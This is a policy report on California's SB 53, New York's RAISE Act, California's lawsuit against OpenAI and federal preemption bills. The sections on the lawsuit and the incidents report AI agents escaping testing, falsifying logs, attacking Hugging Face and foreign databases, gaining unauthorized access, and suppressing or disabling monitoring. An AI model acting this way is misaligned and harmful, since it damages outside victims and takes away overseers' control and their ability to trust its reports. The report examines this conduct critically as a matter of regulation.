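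Both states exempt these summaries from public records laws. Secrecy has a real purpose, because a detailed account of how a model evades monitoring could help attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from comparing a company's confidential account with its public one, so only the state agencies are in a position to notice a contradiction.

### Outside evaluators and the case for audits

Developers have to disclose their use of outside evaluators but do not have to use any, so a company can comply by saying it used none. If it hires evaluators, it can choose them, decide what they may examine and end the arrangement.

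LawAI adds that SB 53 does not protect evaluation companies from retaliation. If an evaluator told the attorney general that a developer had hidden a dangerous test result, the developer could refuse to work with it again, which is a serious risk for evaluators that depend on a few large laboratories for access.

A mandatory audit would check whether the company had done what it promised. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes such a requirement in an earlier text of the RAISE Act. Each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish the auditor's summary report with any necessary redactions, and send a copy to the state's homeland security division. The developer would also have had to keep the report for as long as it used the model and for five years afterward.

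The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the benefit of giving outsiders access. METR and Redwood Research found the falsified logs using access that OpenAI granted, but that access did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. A legal duty could let an auditor examine both.

Opponents of mandatory audits can point to the lack of settled standards for testing frontier models. A company could pass an audit against its own weak framework, as Gallagher warned, and the public could mistake that for a finding that its models were safe. There are also few qualified evaluators, and giving them access to sensitive systems creates more opportunities for theft. An auditor that the developer selects and pays may be lenient to avoid losing a client.

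These objections are stronger against audits that judge whether a model is safe than against audits of compliance. An auditor checking whether a company carried out a promised test before release mainly needs the company's records, and does not have to decide what the test should have been. The shortage of auditors is a better argument for delay, which is why the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed starting audits in 2030.

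In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed laws that create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). His office called them the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

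StateScoop describes a system for organizing and registering auditors, although that headline suggests a general duty to undergo audits. In October, LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) still described mandatory audits as something California wanted. The laws therefore probably make it easier to find an auditor without requiring every frontier developer to hire one. In a November Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

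### The agencies in California and New York

California divides the work among existing agencies, while New York has created a specialized office.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports and internal-risk summaries | Cal OES | The DFS office |
| Can make rules | Cal OES, but only to accept equivalent federal standards for incident reporting | DFS, as needed to carry out the Act |
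| Recommends changes to the law | The Department of Technology, on the definitions of covered models and developers | The DFS office, on the whole Act |
| Can sue for violations | The attorney general | The attorney general, through a new AI unit |
| Pays for oversight | The state; SB 53 sets aside no money for enforcement and charges developers no fee | Large frontier developers |

California sends incident reports to Cal OES, an agency that knows how to respond to emergencies. But whether a developer has violated its framework is usually a legal and technical question, and the staff who read the summaries do not work for the attorney general, the official who can sue. LawAI argues that both offices need access to specialized expertise and should work closely together.

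Cal OES has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who contributed to the Carnegie report while at the University of Oxford. The same report shows how strong the competition for such people is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball has moved to OpenAI.

New York's office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on 21 September that its first full-time employee would be Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. As deputy director, he is responsible for rolling out the RAISE Act, which takes effect a little over three months after his appointment.

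The attorney general's AI unit is just as new. According to EconoTimes, James announced it on 17 November, chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it, and said hiring was under way. The unit will enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws and help investigators elsewhere in the office. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026) adds that the unit is also meant to protect residents' privacy.

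New York can expand its oversight without asking the legislature for more money, because large frontier developers must pay the full cost of administering the Act. The law requires "pro rata" shares but does not specify how to calculate them. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and six developers register. Equal shares would be $1 million each. If DFS instead split the cost in proportion to revenue, a company with half of the six developers' combined revenue would pay $3 million. Either amount would be small for companies of this size, but a regulator funded by a handful of companies may face pressure from them to keep its budget low.

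DFS could use its rulemaking power to fix some of the statute's weaknesses, for example by specifying what an internal-risk summary must contain. It has regulated cybersecurity at financial companies for almost a decade, which DWT thinks may encourage it to take a leading role in AI. A rule requiring outside audits would be harder to defend, since lawmakers removed audits from an earlier draft. Hochul has said the state could also investigate an AI "kill switch", but DFS would probably need a new law to require one.

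If the federal government adopted its own rules for incident reports, both states would let developers follow an approved federal standard instead of the state's. Only New York would still require a copy of each report, so Cal OES could stop receiving reports once it approved a federal system.

As of early December 2026, DFS does not appear to have proposed any detailed rules under the Act, so developers may have to rely on the statute alone to decide what to include in their first internal-risk summaries to New York.

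## Penalties and the first enforcement cases

Only the state attorneys general can enforce the safety duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the most they can win under either law is a fine. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older and broader laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents.

### Who can sue, and for how much

California's attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53 if a large frontier developer does any of the following:

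- fails to publish a required document, or to send one to the state;
- makes a false or misleading statement that SB 53 bans;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own frontier AI framework.

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. The RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

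Neither statute defines what counts as one violation. In California, a company that publishes a required report 90 days late has probably committed one violation, because SB 53 sets no daily fine. The number of violations is harder to predict if a company repeats one misleading claim in a system card, a blog post and three interviews.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million in California. In New York it would be $7 million if a court counted one first violation and two later ones. A company sued over all three at once might argue that each was a first violation, which would lower the New York maximum to $3 million.

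Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit rises with the size of the company. The table compares a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue with Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had about $400 billion in revenue in 2025.

| Maximum fine | Company with $500 million in revenue | Alphabet |
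|---|---|---|
| California, three violations | $3 million (0.6% of revenue) | $3 million (0.00075%) |
| New York, one first and two later violations | $7 million (1.4%) | $7 million (0.00175%) |
| European Union, a single fine | €15 million (about 3.5%, at $1.15 to the euro) | About $12 billion (3%) |

The smaller company takes in $3 million in a little over two days, and Alphabet in about four minutes. California would have to prove 12,000 violations, each severe enough for the maximum fine, to match the EU's maximum fine for Alphabet. The EU figures are also maximums, and the Commission must keep its fines proportionate.

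The laws cap fines at amounts that matter least to the companies with the most powerful models, for which breaking a safety promise could easily be cheaper than keeping it. If an extra week of safety testing delayed a product expected to bring in $10 million a day, the delay would cost $70 million in revenue, 70 times California's maximum fine of $1 million for skipping the test. The fine is only part of the deterrent, because a company that a court found had broken its own safety promises might also lose customers and government contracts.

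### What neither law permits

A developer could publish an honest summary showing that its new model gives serious help with biological weapons, and then release the model. If the developer's framework allowed the release, neither attorney general would have a claim under these laws. The attorneys general also cannot use either law to recall a model or stop a training run. The European Commission, by contrast, can restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market.

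Neither law provides for court orders to enforce its publication and reporting duties. If a company refused to publish a transparency report, California could fine it under SB 53 but would need another law to make it publish the report.

Neither law lets private parties sue over disclosure failures. A hospital that lost patient records to an escaped AI agent could not sue under SB 53 over the developer's omission of a test result from its report. It would have to bring an ordinary claim, such as negligence, and prove that the developer's carelessness caused the loss. California's one exception is for whistleblowers, who can sue over retaliation.

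### From the investigation to the subpoena

In 2025, before the attack, Bonta helped clear OpenAI's restructuring and signed a binding agreement with the company that included security commitments. One was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico.

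By early September 2026, Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the attack. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He was also watching whether the rest of the industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights.

On 30 September, Attorney General Rob Bonta told a business conference that his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). He called the work "all hands on deck". The same day, his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. By then the inquiry extended beyond Hugging Face. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes the inquiry as covering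 multiple incidents that resulted from OpenAI's operations and models.

The subpoena let the state demand information, which SB 53 does not expressly allow Cal OES to do.

### The complaint of 16 November

Bonta filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court 47 days after serving the subpoena. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties the state has not yet named.

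In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He argues that the company protects the models it releases but deliberately removes or omits those protections while it trains and tests new ones. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

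He also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's introduction does not define a loss of control or rank the incidents by severity, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI's agents attacked 80 outside organizations. Since SB 53 rarely requires a report when nobody is hurt, the state probably learned the total through an investigation rather than the law's reporting system.

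Bonta also alleges that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software components, in May and June, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). RubyGems administrators suspended new registrations for several days in May and removed more than 500 packages. Agents allegedly made about 17,000 edits to the website DseWiki. According to the complaint, agents also attacked foreign government databases containing health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

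Bonta bases his deception claim on the difference between these events and OpenAI's public assurances. He alleges that the company promised robust monitoring and secure test environments, then failed to follow its own policies. One of those policies, the Preparedness Framework, called for continuous monitoring that OpenAI did not put in place, according to the AI-assisted Headwaters Wire report *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

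He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry by refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about. He alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This allegation is hard to judge without knowing how much material the state requested and what deadlines it set. The lawsuit should help settle the matter because it lets the state seek documents and sworn testimony under a judge's supervision.

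Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change the practices he challenges, give up the profits from them and end the alleged danger to the public. He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

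Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or try to restrain the models through written instructions.

That is a weak defense in court, however, since a company can be liable even if its competitors take similar risks. It also does not answer the deception claim. If OpenAI promised continuous monitoring and did not provide it, the promise was misleading regardless of what its competitors did.

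The improvements matter more to the orders Bonta wants, because a court is less likely to impose new safeguards on a company that has already adopted them. Bonta responds that the danger continues, citing OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### Whether the suit relies on SB 53

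The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. Neither the caption nor Bonta's introduction cites SB 53. News reports describe the same two claims. For example, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) gives the legal basis as state consumer protection law and public nuisance.

SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is "unlawful" if it violates almost any other law, so Bonta could argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework and thereby engaged in unfair competition. Lawyers call this borrowing, and the borrowed statute need not appear in the caption.

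It is unclear whether Bonta makes that argument. The caption suggests he is not seeking SB 53's own penalties of up to $1 million, since a separate claim for them would probably be listed there. If he uses SB 53 only to prove a violation of the general law, the maximum penalty is that law's $2,500 per violation.

Bonta has reasons to avoid SB 53. Cal OES had already taken the position that the attack did not meet the threshold for an incident report, and OpenAI would cite it in its defense. A claim that OpenAI broke its framework would also reopen the dispute over which of its two frameworks counts. Under the general law, he can use a broken promise in either framework as evidence of deception.

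As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have brought any public enforcement action under SB 53, including over the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute or the later complaint about missing risk tiers. In February, Fortune (2026) suggested that the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute could set a precedent as the first test of the law.

### Why the general laws may offer more

The Unfair Competition Law covers conduct that SB 53 does not. To prove a fraudulent practice, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. He does not have to show that anyone was injured, that a model deceived its developer or that the danger could have killed more than 50 people.

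It also offers stronger remedies. A judge can order a company to change how it tests its models, which no official can do under SB 53, and can order it to return money.

Fines under the general law are sometimes much smaller than those under SB 53. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, so it takes 400 violations to equal one maximum fine under SB 53. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two main defendants, the fines would total at most $400,000.

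But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation but counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications. If a court similarly counted each time OpenAI gave a customer a misleading safety assurance, the total could far exceed any penalty available under SB 53. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, the maximum would be $44 million per defendant. The second method seems less likely because the alleged violations are OpenAI's business practices, not its agents' individual actions.

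Public nuisance law gives the state another way to seek changes. A public nuisance is something that harms or obstructs a considerable number of people, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. Courts can order whoever is responsible to remove the danger or pay for its removal. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint in homes.

It is less certain that this idea applies to AI testing. Lead paint stays on a wall until someone removes it, but the attack on Hugging Face ended in July, so Bonta has to persuade the court that OpenAI's continuing tests are themselves a danger to the public. The 80 incidents support that argument because they suggest a recurring failure.

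OpenAI may also argue that California's legislature has already decided, in SB 53, which AI risks to regulate and how. The California Supreme Court's decision in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) gives that argument limited support. The court held that nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that another law clearly permits, but added that a law does not permit conduct merely by failing to prohibit it. SB 53 does not require companies to report every escape, but it does not permit them to let agents attack outsiders. It also states that its duties are in addition to those in other laws.

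SB 53 provides no fine if a smaller frontier developer fails to report a critical safety incident, but California's attorney general might be able to treat that failure as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law and seek $2,500 for each violation, along with a court order. New York's attorney general can similarly seek court orders against businesses that repeatedly break the law, which could supplement the RAISE Act's fines from January 2027.

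SB 53 still has one large advantage over the general laws, because its duties apply before anything goes wrong. Bonta could sue under the general laws only after agents had attacked other people's systems and OpenAI or the victims had disclosed the attacks. The documents SB 53 requires can also strengthen a later case under those laws, because a detailed public promise is easier to compare with a company's conduct.

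### Other states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT*, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. He brought the case under the state's general law on deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law.

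Boone reports that by the time California filed its case, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. The states allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

These suits concern a product already in public use, while California's case concerns experiments inside the company. Most of the harms the suits describe would fall outside SB 53 even if they had occurred in California. A chatbot encouraging one person's suicide, however terrible, does not meet the law's definition of a "catastrophic risk".

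Officials from 15 states, including some without a frontier AI law, also wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack became public. They demanded its records of the incident, an account of every step it took in response and details of any earlier break-ins by its agents. They cited possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy law, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. OpenAI promised them a technical report and said it would publish its findings.

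## Attempts in Washington to override state AI laws

Members of Congress and the White House have tried since May 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, first with a ten-year moratorium, then with an executive order, and most recently with bills that would replace the state laws with federal safety rules. None of these attempts has suspended SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The recent bills are the most serious threat to the two laws because they offer supporters of AI safety federal rules in exchange.

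### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban covered any law that would "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to develop or use. SB 53 was still a bill at the time, and the moratorium would have prevented California from enforcing it until 2035. The moratorium contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws it blocked.

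In the Senate, supporters tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it would qualify for a budget bill. They later shortened it to five years in a compromise that collapsed within days. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. That margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the campaign for the moratorium, voted to remove it after the compromise failed.

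*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise hoped to add it to the annual defense bill, but the final bill did not include it.

### The executive order of 11 December 2025

President Trump then acted without Congress by issuing an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order could not repeal a state statute by itself, so it directed federal agencies to use lawsuits, funding and their own rules against state AI laws. California had the most to lose because, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

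| Part of the order | What it called for | How it could affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | A Justice Department team that challenges state AI laws in court | The team could ask a judge to block either law |
| Review of state laws | A Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws, including any that compel disclosure in violation of the Constitution | Both laws compel disclosure, so the department could list them |
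| Funding conditions | Limits on part of a $42 billion broadband program for states with onerous laws, and possible conditions on other grants | A state could lose money, or agree not to enforce its law in order to keep it |
| Federal Communications Commission | A proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models | The commission could try to displace the state reporting duties |
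| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A policy statement on state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs | Probably little, since neither law regulates a model's answers |
| Legislative recommendation | A White House proposal for a federal law that preempts state laws | Congress could displace both laws by adopting it |

The order criticized a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination by name, but not SB 53. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. As of early December, the task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and no agency appears to have withheld money or adopted a preemptive rule because of either law.

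The order did not make California or New York retreat. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act eight days after Trump issued the order, and New York later opened its registration system. In 2026, Illinois passed a third frontier safety law, SB 315, which requires outside audits that neither California nor New York requires. Some legislatures may still have dropped or weakened bills to avoid a dispute with Washington, but that effect is hard to measure.

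The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed every federal effort to preempt state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The White House published its legislative recommendation in March 2026 and argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep general laws against fraud, laws that protect children and consumers, and control over zoning and their own use of AI. Under that division, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would fall within the area reserved for the federal government.

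### The June 2026 draft and its duties for developers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan proposal on 4 June 2026. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), copies much of SB 53 and adds audits, stronger penalties and a federal agency to oversee them.

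The draft uses the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue test for a large frontier developer, but it exempts companies with revenue of $50 million or less. A startup that had raised billions of dollars but had no sales yet would therefore have no duties under the draft, whereas in California it must publish transparency reports and report incidents.

A large frontier developer would have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering nearly the same subjects as California requires. The important difference is that the Commerce Department could set rules for the frameworks' "minimum quality" and for the thresholds and methods in them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) uses xAI to show why this matters. He says the company complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework in general terms,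 and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

The ban on false statements is weaker than California's. It covers only statements in transparency reports that the developer knows are inaccurate, so a chief executive who misled the public in an interview would not violate it.

The incident rules are broader. A developer would have 15 days to report any unauthorized access to model weights, loss of control of a model, or failure of risk-mitigation measures, even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified as a loss of control. The draft has no separate category for a model that deceives its developer, although falsified logs might count as a failure of risk mitigation. Developers would still have to report imminent danger to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

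Under the draft, the maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A company that published a required report 90 days late could owe $90 million, compared with probably $1 million in California. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests the federal penalties might still be less strict, because the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine a day. That would matter only if a court found several violations on the same day. Courts could also order a developer to comply, which they cannot do under SB 53.

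Any state's attorney general could choose to receive the incident reports and sue under the federal law, even if the state had no frontier AI law of its own. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, so an administration that disliked a state's suit could delay it by filing its own.

### The role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

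The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office in the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, mostly through voluntary agreements with companies. The June draft would establish it by statute and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The draft would also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

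CAISI would receive the incident reports and recommend changes to the definitions, as agencies do in California and New York. Its larger task would be licensing private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. Every large frontier developer would have to hire one within a year and undergo an audit every six months. The auditors could demand unredacted records and interview staff, and CAISI could order an extra audit after a critical safety incident.

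An auditor would check both whether a company had followed its own framework and whether the framework was good enough. Under the draft's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. A company could therefore fail its audit by perfectly following a weak framework. This answers the objection that audits would only test companies against their own rules.

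Bullock sees a gap in the draft because it does not clearly require a developer to fix a safeguard that an auditor finds inadequate, although CAISI could punish the developer for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records. The auditor would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The exception, for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, requires clear and convincing evidence.

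The whistleblower section covers contractors and former employees, whom SB 53 excludes or does not clearly include, and gives workers who win their cases twice their lost pay. But it protects only reports of violations of federal AI law. An engineer who warned officials about a dangerous but lawful experiment would have no federal protection. Bullock considers this a serious defect, since California already protects employees who report violations.

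### The three-year preemption clause

The June draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development includes training, fine-tuning, and testing whether a model is safe enough to release. The ban and the federal duties on transparency and audits would end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them.

The preemption clause would take effect immediately, but developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. If the draft became law on 1 January 2027, California would lose the power to enforce its framework rule that day. The federal replacement might not apply until 1 January 2028 and would expire on 1 January 2030. Developers could therefore have no framework duty for up to a third of the preemption period, though they would owe federal transparency reports from the start.

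States would keep their general laws, their common law, and their rules that apply after a developer deploys a model. California could therefore probably continue its consumer protection and public nuisance suit against OpenAI. It would have more trouble using a breach of SB 53 as evidence of an unlawful business practice.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office also expected it to preempt a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks for AI-generated content. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the preemption clause could displace all three frontier laws.

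Bullock thinks the clause would reach much further. He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice as well as what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred the state from doing. By the same reasoning, a child safety law for chatbots could be invalid if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock also expects the clause to invalidate parts of a Texas law against AI systems built to produce child sexual abuse material.

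He is more concerned that the clause would stop states from passing laws against new dangers in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable. He calls the draft the best federal framework for AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He would accept a narrower trade in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents replaced only the equivalent state rules.

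### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised and narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had attacked Hugging Face. One cosponsor, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, described the episode as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

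The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bases its heavier duties partly on spending, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed. A frontier developer counts as large if, over the preceding three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A company with $400 million in annual revenue, which California exempts from its framework rule, would need a federal framework if it met the $1 billion spending threshold.

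Large developers would have to pass a yearly audit of their compliance with their own frameworks. Only very large developers would need a licensed organization to continuously judge whether their safeguards were adequate. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have the regulatory role that the June draft gave to CAISI. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and could later raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them.

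The FRONTIER Act keeps the June draft's rules on stolen weights and loss of control and restores California's deception category. The Hugging Face attack could therefore qualify in two ways.

The largest addition is a power to stop a dangerous model. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its training, release or internal use. The process would have several steps:

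1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it only after a new finding based on current facts.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

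An order would normally also cover later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid it through distillation. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

The preemption clause is much closer to the trade Bullock wanted. It applies to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, and says that general laws, protections for minors and rules for companies that use AI would survive. The narrower clause is as much of a threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a broader one would be, because those three subjects cover most of the two laws' duties.

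Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill an improvement on the June draft but objected that it still preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The table compares what each text would put in place of the state duties.

| Subject | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer chooses its own safeguards | Commerce may set minimum standards | Commerce must set minimum standards |
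| Outside audits | None | Every six months for large developers | Yearly for large developers, with continuous assessment of very large ones |
| Loss of control without injury | No report | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | California protects reports of violations and of some lawful dangers | Protects reports of violations of federal AI law, including by contractors | No whistleblower section |
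| Power to suspend a model | None | None | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Usual maximum fine | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

### The Senate talks and other bills

By September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most important Senate negotiations involved Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

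According to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the senators were considering a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but it was impossible to tell how many because the senators had not published any text.

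A duty of care would go further than the disclosure duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because a developer could violate it by having weak safeguards, even if it described them honestly. The duty's effect would depend largely on who tested the models, which the negotiators had not settled. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test the models.

An older bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing program before release. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who warn officials about a substantial and specific danger, even if no one has broken the law. Bullock considers Grassley's bill the best template for the whistleblower rules that the Obernolte-Trahan proposals lack.

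LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. As of early December, Congress had passed neither that bill nor any competing one. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### The case for one national rule

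Supporters of preemption mainly argue that a company should not have to follow different safety rules in every state. Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on." Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, contrasted its uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork." *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes a supporter of the June draft who warned that separate state rules would hold back American companies "while doing little to improve consumer protections."

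This argument is weaker for frontier safety than for other areas of AI law. The California and New York laws are so similar that following both adds little cost for companies that spend billions of dollars on training. The argument would be stronger if states adopted conflicting audit rules or safety standards.

Bullock makes a better case, based on the federal government's abilities. If AI soon creates severe national security risks, the response will require technical experts, access to intelligence and experience in writing complex rules. States have much less of each, and the federal government cannot acquire them within days of an emergency, so he concludes that Congress should begin building a capable regulator now.

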